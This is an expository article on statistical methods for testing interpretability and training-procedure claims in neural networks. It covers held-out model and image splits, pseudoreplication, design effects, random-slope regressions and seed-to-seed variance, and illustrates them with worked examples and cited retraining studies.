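# Testing interpretability results on new models versus new images

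## What is being claimed, and what is held out

Interpretability researchers try to explain what trained neural networks do by examining their internals. Many of their results are claims such as "in image classifiers trained this way, feature X predicts errors." A feature is a measurable quantity in a network's internal activity, such as how strongly a group of artificial neurons responds to a cluttered background. The claim means that the networks tend to mislabel images on which X is high. If a researcher confirms this on ten networks and a thousand images, the claim still covers every classifier trained that way, but only ten have been tested. Testing those ten on new images would leave open whether an eleventh network would behave the same way.

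A model is one trained neural network, with the particular weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produced by one training run. A training procedure is the architecture, the data, the loss function that training tries to lower, and the settings used to produce a model. One procedure can produce any number of different models because the weights start at random values and the data usually arrive in random order. A random seed is the number that fixes those random choices, so a new seed gives a new model from the same procedure. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) points out that even the same seed may not give the same model, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a varying order that no seed controls. Statisticians also use "model" for a fitted equation, such as one that relates X to errors, but "regression" is a clearer term for that here.

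An interpretability result links something measured inside a model to something the model does. A researcher may claim that this link holds for one model, for ten, or for every model the training procedure would produce. The last claim requires a rule for finding the same thing in networks nobody has yet examined, because neuron 212 in one network generally has no special relation to neuron 212 in another that started from different random weights.

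### The grid and its three tests

The measurements fit in a grid with one row for each model and one column for each image. The cell for model 4 and image 310 records how strongly X was active in that model on that image, and whether the model got the image wrong. Analysis software usually takes the grid as a long table with one row per cell, so ten models and a thousand images give ten thousand rows. In that table, it is easy to lose sight of which rows share a model. Gong (2026), in *Toward Machine Learning with the Unit as a Primitive*, makes the same complaint about standard machine learning notation: the index on a training example identifies a record, while the individual behind several records appears only in extra metadata or an unstated convention.

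The researcher finds X and fits the regression on one block of cells, then tests both on another block. The second block can have different images, different models, or both.

| | Images used to find the result | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Models used to find the result | no test | held-out image split |
| New models | held-out model split | double hold-out |

A held-out image split tests the same ten models on new photographs. If X still predicts errors, the result holds for those ten models on other photographs of that sort. A held-out model split tests new models on the original photographs, with all rows from a given model on the same side of the split. If X still predicts errors, this supports a claim about other models from the same training procedure, but only on those photographs. A double hold-out tests new models on new photographs. Of the three tests, only this one matches the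 researcher's claim as worded, which named no particular models or images.

A test on new networks supports claims only about the kinds of networks that were sampled. If the new networks differ from the old ones only in seed, the test covers other seeds but not other architectures. The same limit applies to images. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial written largely for biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note that scans of two eyes from one patient are dependent, and that data pooled from several hospitals cannot support a claim about a new hospital unless the test holds out whole hospitals. Their general rule is to decide first what will be unfamiliar when someone uses the result, and then hold that out.

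By this rule, some claims need much less than a double hold-out. Suppose a hospital runs one classifier and wants to send scans for a second look whenever X is high. The classifier will process new scans every day, but the hospital won't use another model from the same training procedure until someone retrains it. New images are therefore the proper test of the claim "X predicts errors in this classifier", and it would be a mistake to require new models as well. After retraining, the evidence no longer applies, because the new classifier may have the same name and training procedure but has different weights, and nobody has tested X on it.

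Holding out models also works only if they were not used earlier in the analysis. A researcher who scans two thousand candidate features across all ten networks, picks the one that best predicts errors, and only then sets two networks aside has let those two influence the choice of X, even if the regression is never fitted to them. Baygin and colleagues list feature selection before the split among the standard causes of overly optimistic results. The remedy is to repeat the whole search without the held-out models.

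### How a random split of the rows leaks

A random split ignores the grid. The researcher shuffles the ten thousand rows, uses 80% of them to train the regression to predict errors from X, and tests it on the other 20%. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) describes random splitting as the typical strategy and warns that closely related examples, such as proteins with similar sequences, can then end up in both the training and test sets. In the grid, the related examples are rows from the same model.

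It is simple to work out how often a model straddles the split. Let a model have m rows, and let each row go to training with probability p, independently of the others. All m rows go to training with probability p^m, and all m go to testing with probability (1 − p)^m. In every other case the model has rows on both sides, so the probability of a straddle is

1 − p^m − (1 − p)^m

Suppose each row goes independently to the training set with probability p, and otherwise to the test set. With one row per model, the probability that a model has rows in both sets is 0, and splitting by row is the same as splitting by model. With p = 0.8, this probability is 0.67 for a model with five rows, 0.89 with ten and 0.99 with twenty. With a thousand rows it falls short of 1 by roughly 10^−97, so for practical purposes the test set contains no new models.

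The regression can exploit this by learning each model's average. Suppose model A mislabels 10% of the images and model B mislabels 30%. X stays near 1 in A and near 2 in B, and its small fluctuations within each model are unrelated to which images the model gets wrong. A regression fitted to the pooled rows will learn that higher X means more errors. A common score for such predictions is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5. The regression scores about 0.66 on held-out rows from A and B together, but only 0.5 within either model alone. The pooled score is higher because the regression can tell B from A, and B makes more mistakes.

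A third model gives the regression no such help, since its X could be around 3 with any error rate. It is reasonable to ask whether networks with more X also make more mistakes, but A and B provide only two observations for answering that, however many images each has processed. Moving from a random row split to a held-out image split does not fix the problem, because A and B still appear in both the training and test sets. Scoring each model separately would reveal it.

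Repeating the random split does not help, even if a hundred repetitions give nearly the same score. Baygin and colleagues warn against being reassured by such agreement, because when each individual's signature is present on both sides of every split, repetition gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity. Minhas and colleagues recommend leaving out whole groups, which here means whole models.

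Testing on held-out models can still leak information if the test photographs were also used in training. Some photographs are hard for almost any classifier, perhaps because they are blurred or show two objects. If eight models are used for training and two for testing, all on the same thousand photographs, every test photograph has appeared in training eight times. A regression with enough information to identify a photograph can learn that seven of the eight models got it wrong and predict that a ninth will too. That prediction will often be right even if X contributes nothing to it. The size of the problem depends on the regression. A straight line fitted to a single number can hardly memorise a thousand photographs, but a flexible method using dozens of image properties may come close. Testing on new photographs as well removes this advantage, which is a reason to prefer the double hold-out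 even when the researcher cares mostly about new models.

### What counts as one observation

The choice of split determines what a test is about. How much evidence the test provides depends on the unit of analysis, which is what counts as one independent observation. The unit depends on the claim. For a claim about one deployed classifier, the unit is the image, and the researcher has a thousand if the images are independent of one another. For a claim about the training procedure, the unit is the model, and the researcher has ten. Baygin and colleagues give an equivalent example for brain recordings, in which 600 short segments from 30 people count as 30 units if the claim is about new people.

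Krishnamachari advises finding the experimental unit by looking for the level at which the experiment's conditions are independently redrawn. In his example, a student simulates a network, records the delays of a million data packets from one run, and reports a tiny standard error based on n = 1,000,000. Because the run had one layout and one seed, the student has only one experimental unit, observed a million times. Likewise, a new training run draws new starting weights, but passing another image through a trained neural network does not.

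Pseudoreplication means counting dependent measurements as if they were independent observations. The term comes from ecology. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) gives the example of an ecologist who wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. The ecologist puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot on the bottom at each depth, collects them after a month, and finds a significant difference between the two sets. Hurlbert accepts this as evidence that the two spots differ. But two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much, so the ecologist is wrong to read the result as a difference between depths.

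The lake example applies to neural networks with little change. Each depth corresponds to a training procedure, each spot to a trained model, and each bag to an image. If someone trains one network with a new method and one without it, comparing them on a thousand images can show that these two networks differ, but the images provide no information about how much two networks trained by the same method would have differed.

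Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) applied the term to neuroscience, where a few animals can supply hundreds of cells each. In a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Lazic found the error in 12% of papers and suspected it in another 36% that gave too little detail to tell. He gives the example of two rats measured ten times each. Measuring them again makes the estimate for those two rats more precise, but learning more about the rat population requires measuring more rats.

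More recent surveys are no more encouraging. Eleftheriou, Giachetti and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred mouse studies of neurological disorders published between 2001 and 2024, all with designs that allowed repeated measurements from one animal. Most had at least one figure in which the researchers appeared to count cells or other samples from one animal as separate subjects. Eleftheriou and colleagues calculate that in a typical design of this kind, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% can have a true rate of 33%. They also found that the share of affected papers rose after journals tightened their rules on statistical reporting, probably, they think, because fuller reports make the error easier to spot. That seems plausible, but stating the sample size clearly has not led people to choose the right one.

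A better analysis also cannot always make up for unsuitable data. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) compare two ways to test whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. A researcher can weigh the brains of one male and one female five times each, or weigh the brains of five males and five females once each. Both methods give ten measurements, but only the second helps answer the question. They therefore distinguish the things a researcher draws conclusions about from the things a researcher measures, and insist that adding more of the things measured never increases the sample size. In the grid, the researcher draws conclusions about models but measures pairs of a model and an image.

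Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomization and statistical independence. The objection has some force against reviewers who treat any repeated measurement as a fault. But Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication more narrowly, as pairing a design with an analysis that does not suit the hypothesis, so repeated measurements are harmless in themselves. Testing a thousand images per model is useful because it gives a precise value for each model, and the researcher can then compare the values for ten models.

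Psychologists had the reverse problem. They treated the people in an experiment as a sample from a larger population, but treated the words or sentences as if no others existed. Clark criticized this practice in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), who credit Clark and an earlier paper by Coleman, explain that a language has far too many possible words and sentences to list, so any set used in an experiment must be a sample. An effect found in a hundred people tested on twelve sentences may be specific to those sentences. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* extends the argument to brain imaging, where researchers who would distrust a comparison of five people with five others routinely compare equally small sets of pictures.

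An interpretability researcher could make Clark's error by training two hundred networks, testing them all on the same dozen images, and generalizing to new images without allowing for chance in which images were chosen. With ten models and a thousand images, the main risk is generalizing from too few models. But a claim about new models and new images treats both as samples, so the researcher has to allow for chance in both, for example by resampling models and images together.

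## A worked example with ten models and a thousand images

In this constructed example, a researcher trains five image classifiers by procedure A and five by procedure B, each from its own random seed, to find out whether B produces models that are easier to explain. All ten models process the same 1,000 images. For each model on each image, the researcher records an interpretability score, such as how closely a simplified explanation of the model reproduces the model's output. This gives 10,000 rows of data, 5,000 for each procedure. The average score is 0.04 higher for B than for A.

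Whether 0.04 is a large difference depends on how much the scores vary. Within any one model, the scores on different images have a standard deviation of 0.30, called the residual standard deviation. The true averages of models from the same procedure, meaning their average scores over unlimited images, have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the between-model variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. To keep the example simple at first, no image raises or lowers every model's score at once.

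### Two standard errors for the same difference

A standard error is the typical amount an estimate would change if the researcher repeated the study. For a claim about procedures A and B, repeating the study means training ten new models. The usual formula, which assumes independent rows, doesn't account for the variation that comes from training new models.

That formula starts from the variance of a single row, which is 0.05² + 0.30² = 0.0925. The average of 5,000 independent rows would have a variance of 0.0925/5000. The variances of the two averages add up when one is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the difference would be

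√(2 × 0.0925/5000) = 0.0061

The observed difference is z = 0.04/0.0061 ≈ 6.6 standard errors. If A and B were equal and the rows were independent, a difference at least this large would occur with probability p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹¹. On this analysis, the evidence that A and B differ looks extremely strong.

The mistake is in how the formula handles the differences between models. Suppose one of the models from B happens to score 0.06 above the average for its procedure. All 1,000 of its rows are then 0.06 too high, and averaging them does nothing to remove the excess. The average for B contains 5,000 separate residuals but only five separate model deviations. With σ_M for the between-model standard deviation and σ_E for the residual one, its variance is therefore

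σ_M²/5 + σ_E²/5000 = 0.0005 + 0.000018 = 0.000518

Differences between models contribute about 97% of this variance, even though σ_M is only a sixth of σ_E. The correct standard error of the difference between B and A is

√(2(σ_M²/5 + σ_E²/5000)) = 0.032

The difference of 0.04 is now only 1.24 standard errors. In practice the researcher has to estimate σ_M from the ten models, so the ratio is a t statistic, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. It has 8 degrees of freedom, ten for the model averages minus one for each procedure's mean. If the ten averages vary by exactly the expected amount, p is about 0.25. Training ten more models by a single procedure and dividing them into two groups at random would give a difference at least this large about one time in four.

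The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.11, so a p of 0.25 does not mean that the procedures are equal. B could be slightly worse than A, or better by almost three times the observed difference. The row-level interval, from 0.028 to 0.052, would exclude most of that range without good evidence.

The researcher can get the right answer without these formulas by averaging each model's 1,000 scores and running an ordinary t-test on the ten averages. Krishnamachari recommends this as the safe default, with one summary number for each independent run. It works because the spread among the five averages for each procedure includes both the differences between models and the noise left after averaging over images. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, prefer a multilevel regression, which keeps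 every score and estimates the variance between models separately from the variance within them. Because every model has the same number of images, the two methods give essentially the same result here.

The t-test on averages also makes it obvious when a study has too few models. With one model per procedure, or one rat per treatment as in an example from Lazic, averaging leaves a single number in each group, so the test rightly can't be run.

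The same rule applies when each row of data is an experiment on a network instead of an image. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) treats the random seed as the independent unit, so a hundred interventions on one network count as one observation when the question is about networks in general.

### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

Statisticians have a standard way to describe how much grouping reduces the information in a set of rows. It starts with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance among rows that comes from differences between groups. In the example the groups are models, so

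ρ = σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_E²) = 0.0025/0.0925 = 0.027

This is also the correlation between two rows from the same model. It would be 0 if all models had the same true average, and 1 if every image gave the same score within a model. Here it is 0.027, which would be barely visible in a plot of the raw scores. Ignoring it would be a serious error with a thousand images per model, though a researcher might reasonably think it too small to matter.

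The reason is that each row correlates with all the other rows from its model. Let m be the number of rows per model and σ² the variance of one row. The sum of the m rows has variance mσ² from the rows themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different rows. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the rows were independent, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. Grouping multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.027, or about 28. The standard error grows by the square root of this, about 5.3, which is the ratio of 0.032 to 0.0061.

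The effective sample size is the number of independent rows that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals the number of rows divided by the design effect. For each procedure this is 5,000/28, or about 179.

Analysing the data as if each procedure had 179 independent rows would be a mistake, because an effective sample size corrects the standard error but still leaves the researcher with only ten models from which to estimate how much models differ. A normal test with the corrected standard error would give p of about 0.21 instead of 0.25. This gap is small with ten models but grows quickly with fewer.

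### How often the row-level test is wrong

Suppose that A and B are equally good, and that many researchers each train five new models by each procedure and test them on 1,000 images. The differences they observe will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0322. A researcher who treats rows as independent will declare a significant result (p < 0.05) whenever the difference is larger than 1.96 × 0.0061 = 0.0119 in either direction. That threshold is only 0.37 of the true standard error, so if the differences are normally distributed, about 71% of studies will give a false positive instead of the intended 5%.

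A stricter threshold doesn't help much when the standard error is wrong. Even with no true difference, about 53% of the studies would give p < 0.001, and about 21% would show a difference of at least 0.04, which gives p ≤ 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

The false-positive rate also rises as the researcher collects more images:

| Images per model | Standard error if rows were independent | Correct standard error | Effective sample size per procedure | False positives at p < 0.05 |
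|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.068 | 40 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 136 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 0.0322 | 179 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0317 | 184 | 91% |

With ten images per model, ignoring the grouping does little harm, because the noise from images is larger than the differences between models. Adding images averages out that noise but leaves the differences between models, which then look like a difference between procedures in the row-level test. Any two groups of five models will differ at least slightly, so with enough images the test will nearly always give a significant result. A researcher can check this on real networks by comparing two groups that differ only in random seed.

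### More images or more models

The table also shows that testing each model on 10,000 images instead of 1,000 lowers the correct standard error only from 0.0322 to 0.0317. Even with unlimited images, the standard error would not fall below √(2σ_M²/5) = 0.0316, and the effective sample size would not exceed 185. Training ten models per procedure instead of five lowers the standard error to about 0.023. The gain is almost the same if the researcher tests each model on only 500 images to keep the total number of rows the same.

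A similar calculation can help a researcher plan a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.04 at the 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 26 models per procedure, with 1,000 images each. Unlimited images would reduce that to about 25 models.

The example has so far left out images that are easy or hard for every model. A more general description splits each score into an overall average, a deviation for the model, a deviation for the image, and a deviation for that particular pair of model and image. If these deviations are independent, the average over M models and I images has variance

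σ_M²/M + σ_I²/I + σ_MI²/(MI)

Here σ_I² is the variance of the image deviations that all models share. The interaction variance, σ_MI², measures how much an image suits one model better than another. If each model processes each image once, the interaction also absorbs any measurement noise. The constructed example is the special case with σ_I = 0 and σ_MI = 0.30. New data affect the terms as follows:

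| New data | Model term σ_M²/M | Image term σ_I²/I | Interaction term σ_MI²/(MI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More models, same images | shrinks | no change | shrinks |
| More images, same models | no change | shrinks | shrinks |
| Same models and images, measured again | no change | no change | only the part from measurement noise shrinks |

When we compare two procedures on the same images, both averages include the shared image deviations, which cancel when we subtract one average from the other. This is a good reason to use the same images for all the models.

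In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) estimated these terms for small neural networks that learn to find an object in a grid world, with maps in place of images. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 networks with a memory and 30 without one, tested each on 64 maps, and then replayed every test three times because the networks choose their actions partly at random. Among the networks without a memory, the variance in success was 0.0032 between training seeds, 0.0911 between maps, 0.0184 for their interaction, and 0.1313 from the randomness of each replay.

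Setting aside the map differences that all networks share, the seeds account for about 2% of the remaining variance. That is close to the 2.7% in the constructed example, so an intraclass correlation of this size is realistic. With 64 maps, the map term alone produces an uncertainty of about ±7 percentage points in the average success rate on new maps. Only testing more maps can reduce this uncertainty, but a researcher who had learned from the constructed example alone would train more networks instead.

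When the two kinds of network are compared on those 64 maps, the map differences that affect both kinds equally cancel, and Reveron-Fonseca calculates that 21 pairs of networks would be enough to estimate the gap to within 5 points. The same precision for new maps would take 178 pairs, because the gap is larger on some maps than on others. A claim about new images therefore has to allow for the difference between procedures varying from image to image, while a claim about the images in the study does not.

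Replaying the tests helped more with one measure than with the other. For detecting a 5-point gap in success, using three replays instead of one reduced the number of pairs needed only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation was between networks. The study also recorded a yes-or-no verdict on whether each network had learned the task, and 76% of the variation in that verdict was evaluation noise. Detecting a 10-point gap in the verdict took 93 pairs with one replay and 46 with three. The best use of a budget can therefore depend on the measure, even for the same networks and task.

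σ_M also depends on what the researcher counts as one training procedure. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) ran 9,000 training experiments with three algorithms that learn to classify images from a few examples. They varied the random seed and the training settings, such as the learning rate, and fitted a regression with a separate variance for each. The settings accounted for about 79% of the variance not due to the choice of algorithm and optimizer, and the seed for about 1%. If "procedure A" means one exact set of settings, the models may be quite similar. If it means the algorithm with any sensible settings, a researcher who varies only the seed will seriously underestimate σ_M.

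### A relation measured within each model

Many interpretability claims concern a relation inside each model, such as "when feature X is high, the model makes larger errors". Averages over images give little information about this relation. The natural measure is the slope from regressing error on X separately for each model. In another constructed example, five models from a single procedure are each tested on 1,000 images. X and the size of the error are both measured in standard deviations, so a slope of 0.30 means that the error is on average 0.30 standard deviations larger when X is one standard deviation higher. The five slopes are 0.30, 0.25, 0.02, −0.05 and 0.28.

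Their average is 0.16. If the researcher pools all 5,000 rows and fits one line, the slope is also 0.16, with a standard error of about 1/√5000 = 0.014. That gives a z of about 11, which appears conclusive.

But the claim is about models the procedure could produce, so the sample size is five. The five slopes have a standard deviation of 0.163, so the standard error of their average is 0.163/√5 = 0.073. This gives a t of about 2.2 on 4 degrees of freedom, with p near 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the average slope runs from −0.04 to 0.36.

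The images provide strong evidence about the individual models. Each slope has a standard error of about 1/√1000 = 0.032, so the relation clearly exists in three of the models and is weak or absent in the other two. No model has a slope near the average of 0.16. Reporting only the pooled slope would hide the fact that X seems to matter in some networks and not in others. Finding out why would probably be more useful than estimating the average more precisely.

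A regression on these data needs both a random intercept, which gives each model its own average error, and a random slope, which lets the effect of X vary between models. A common approach to grouped data is to fit only the random intercept. This allows some models to make larger errors than others on all images, but it doesn't solve the problem because it still assumes that X has the same effect in every model.

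Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain the distinction in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* with the example of a pet-food company that tests two recipes. Over 28 days the company serves 56 meals, but only to seven cats. A random intercept accounts for some cats eating more than others at every meal, but only a random slope accounts for some cats preferring one of the recipes. If four of the seven happen to prefer recipe 2, serving the same cats more meals will confirm that preference without showing what other cats would choose.

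The standard error shows exactly what goes wrong. Let σ_S² be the variance of the true slopes between models, and σ_R² the residual variance around each model's line. In the form that Aarts and colleagues give for such data, the squared standard error of the average slope is

σ_S²/M + σ_R²/(MI)

A regression without random slopes leaves out σ_S²/M. In the example, that term is about 0.0051 and the other term is 0.0002, so the regression omits about 96% of the variance. Adding random intercepts doesn't fix this, because they account for variance in the models' average errors. The formula doesn't include that variance, since shifting all of a model's errors by the same amount doesn't change its slope.

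A regression with random intercepts alone can give even more false positives than a plain t-test on the rows. Aarts and colleagues simulated thousands of data sets in which an effect varied between groups but averaged zero. When the groups also had very different averages, the t-test gave false positives in up to about 35% of cases, and the regression in up to about 50%. The random intercepts removed the differences between group averages from the residual noise, which shrank a standard error that was already too small. Tests on one summary per group and regressions with random slopes both kept the rate near 5%.

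Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) accept that regressions with only random intercepts can produce more false positives, but they object that including every possible random effect, random slopes among them, reduces the chance of detecting a real effect. Barr and colleagues had found in simulations that this loss was usually small, even when the slopes didn't vary. The disagreement matters most when it is unclear whether the slopes differ. In the five-model example, they differ about five times as much as chance variation in the images would explain, so there is no good case for assuming a common slope.

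More images would not help much here either. With unlimited images per model, the standard error would fall only from 0.073 to 0.071. With five more models, for a total of ten, and the same average and spread, the standard error would fall to 0.051 and p would be near 0.01.

### A measured design effect

The constructed example has a design effect of 28. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a design effect of about 40 for a test of how well language models recommend repairs for industrial equipment. Its data are grouped by rule rather than by model. Engineers wrote 118 rules linking sensor readings to possible faults, and the researchers generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions from them, about 45 per rule. A language model that gets one question from a rule right will often get the others right. The average intraclass correlation is 0.896, which gives a design effect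 of 1 + 44 × 0.896, or about 40, and an effective sample size of about 130 questions.

The choice of unit clearly affected the p-value in their comparison of the two best language models. A test that treated all the questions as independent gave p = 0.15, while a test on the average score for each rule gave p = 0.51. Both tests concern whether the same two models would rank the same way on new rules, not how much a language model would change if its developer trained it again.

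The figure of 40 is probably too high. Confidence intervals based on the rule averages were 3.2 times as wide as those based on independent questions, which implies a design effect of only about 10. The spread of the rule averages also suggests a lower figure. For a language model that answers 60% of the questions correctly, it implies a correlation of about 0.18 between two questions from the same rule. The researchers may instead have calculated the reliability of a rule's average over 45 questions, which would be near 0.9 for the same data. Putting that value into the design-effect formula would count the 45 questions twice. Even with a design effect of 10, the 5,180 questions are worth only about 500 independent ones.

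## Comparing models that differ only in random seed

Networks that differ only in random seed come from the same training procedure, so if a test finds a significant difference between the procedures behind two such networks, it is a false positive. Researchers can use seed-only comparisons to check a statistical method on real networks instead of made-up numbers. Two studies from 2023 retrained networks with only the seed changed, and their results seem to conflict. In one, retraining medical imaging systems often produced a "significant" difference. In the other, thousands of retrained image classifiers were almost equally accurate.

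### Retraining medical imaging systems

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained published systems for analysing scans several times each on the same data. Three of the systems were diagnostic and looked for prostate cancer in MRI scans, pancreatic cancer in CT scans, and malignant lung nodules in CT scans. Each system is an ensemble, a group of networks that pool their predictions, with five networks for prostate and pancreas and twenty for lungs. The researchers trained the prostate and pancreas ensembles 7 times each and the lung ensemble 10 times. Each training run produces a whole ensemble, so the ensemble counts as the model here. The AUROC for diagnosing a patient differed between the best and worst runs by about 0.02 for prostate and lungs and 0.04 for pancreas.

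Researchers usually compare two such systems by paired bootstrapping. To test whether system B is better than system A, they run both on the same test scans. They then draw a new test set from those scans at random, with replacement, so that some scans appear more than once and others not at all. The method is called paired because both systems' predictions for a scan are kept together in the draw. Researchers calculate the difference in AUROC on the new set, then repeat the draw and the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of draws in which B does no better than A.

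Every draw changes the scans but keeps the same two trained systems. A low p-value is therefore evidence that this B would beat this A on other scans of the same sort, which may well be true even if the same procedure produced both. In that case, it would be wrong to conclude that B's procedure is better than A's. Researchers who propose a new training method usually want to draw a conclusion about procedures, but they often have only one run of each.

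Bosma and colleagues compared each ensemble with all the others from the same procedure. Of 174 comparisons, 26 (15%) gave p < 0.05, 12 (6.9%) gave p < 0.01, and 3 (1.7%) gave p < 0.001. A correct test would give 5%, 1% and 0.1%. As in the constructed example, a stricter threshold does not fix the problem. The error rate is 3 times the correct rate at 0.05 and 17 times the correct rate at 0.001.

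### How much evidence the 174 comparisons contain

The 174 comparisons come from only 24 ensembles, in two groups of seven and one group of ten. Comparing every pair within each group in both orders gives 42 + 42 + 90 = 174 comparisons, but only 87 distinct pairs. Because the test is one-sided, the two p-values for a pair add up to about 1 and cannot both be below 0.05. The 26 significant results must therefore come from 26 different pairs, or 30% of the 87. A correct test would give a significant result in one direction or the other for 10% of pairs. The error rate is still three times too high, but "15%" understates how often two runs of the same procedure looked different.

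The pairs are also not independent. One unusually weak prostate ensemble could perform significantly worse than all six of the others and so account for six of the 26 significant results. Bosma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 9.6% to 20.2% for the 15%, using a formula that treats all 174 comparisons as independent. This is pseudoreplication, and their paper warns against a closely related mistake.

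It probably does not overturn the result. If the differences between runs varied about 1.6 times as much as the bootstrap standard error implies, we would expect 15%, 7% and 3%, which are close to the three percentages observed. With 24 ensembles in three groups, an estimate of that spread has 21 degrees of freedom. If the scores are roughly normal and the spread is the same for all three tasks, the interval for the 15% becomes about 9% to 23%, which still excludes 5%. But the spread may differ between tasks, and three procedures with one test set each cannot establish a rate for medical imaging in general.

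The researchers also compared the individual networks inside the ensembles. They made 22,180 comparisons among only 270 networks, and 16% had p < 0.05. Networks in the same ensemble trained on different portions of the data, so many of these pairs differed in more than the seed.

### Testing the scores of whole runs

Bosma and colleagues recommend a permutation test on run-level scores. A researcher runs each of the two training procedures several times, say ten, and records one score per run. If the procedures are equivalent, the labels "A" and "B" are arbitrary, and every split of the twenty scores into two groups of ten is equally likely. The researcher shuffles the labels thousands of times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles in which the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. Like a t-test on model averages, the test treats the run as the unit of analysis.

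In 30,000 simulated comparisons between identical procedures, the permutation test gave p < 0.05 in 4.7% of cases and p < 0.001 in 0.07%. These simulations used artificial predictions, so the 4.7% is not strictly comparable with the 15% from real retrained ensembles. Checking the permutation test on real systems would have taken far more training than the researchers could do. But the argument about arbitrary labels holds for any distribution of scores, and the simulation mainly confirms that the test behaves as the argument predicts.

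The computing time is a serious drawback. One prostate or pancreas ensemble took about 180 hours on a graphics processor, so ten runs of two procedures would take 3,600 hours, close to the study's whole computing budget. But too few runs make a significant result impossible. With three runs per procedure, the six scores can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 0.10. With four runs per procedure, it is about 0.03. *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies for Retinal Optic Disc* compares ways of preparing eye images with three seeds each, and reports only means and standard deviations because a two-sided signed-rank test on three runs can never reach p < 0.05. Reporting only these figures seems better than running a significance test on the thousands of images.

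Retraining could also change the results of competitions. In the PI-CAI challenge for detecting prostate cancer, the five best teams scored 0.757, 0.752, 0.752, 0.742 and 0.740. When Bosma and colleagues retrained their own prostate system, its scores on the same scale had a standard deviation of 0.013, more than twice the leader's margin. They simulated retraining all five entries with that standard deviation, and the leader won again only 38% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if all five teams were equally good.

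If anything, the 38% is probably too high, because the simulation treats each published score as the method's true average, and the leader of a close contest has usually had some luck. The simulation also assumes that the other teams' methods vary as much as the one system the researchers retrained.

A later study found the same problem in segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours in a scan. Bosma and colleagues had judged segmentation stable on the basis of two tasks. Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg (2024), in *Random effects during training*, trained one segmentation method with 50 seeds on each of three problems and compared the best seed with the other 49 using standard paired tests. On a held-out test set, the best seed was significantly better than between 0% and 76% of the others, depending on the problem. With five-fold cross-validation, in which every scan takes a turn as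 test data, the range was 10% to 38%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 15%, because the best of 50 seeds will beat more of the others than a randomly chosen seed would. They do show that a researcher who tries many seeds for a new method, publishes the best, and tests it against a single run of the old one can find a significant difference even if the new method is no better.

### Lucky seeds on new images

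Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained small networks on a much larger scale, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. He trained 60,000 networks for each of four durations: 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. At 64 epochs, the average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between networks, and some seeds reached more than 95%.

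To find out whether those seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on both. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this relation had almost disappeared. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter were only 0.02 points above average.

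Held-out images are the right test here because the claim is about particular networks, and training new ones with another seed would not test it. The 60,000 networks allowed Jordan to estimate how much networks from this procedure differ in general.

In the notation of the worked example, the variance between networks on a fixed set of I test images is roughly

σ_M² + σ_MI²/I

Here σ_M² is the variance in true accuracy, and the interaction term comes from networks happening to get different test images right. Jordan calculated it from the share of networks, ε_i, that misclassified each image i. If a network's error on one image makes its errors on other images neither more nor less likely, this term equals

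(1/I²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

The assumption of independent errors fits the data well. For example, 36.2% of networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of networks should classify both correctly, and 21.8% did. Among almost 50 million pairs of images, only five differed from the prediction by more than 2 percentage points.

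Independent errors alone would give the networks' scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance leaves a true standard deviation, σ_M, of about 0.033 points. So about 95% of the variance between the networks' scores came from chance in how each network did on those particular test images.

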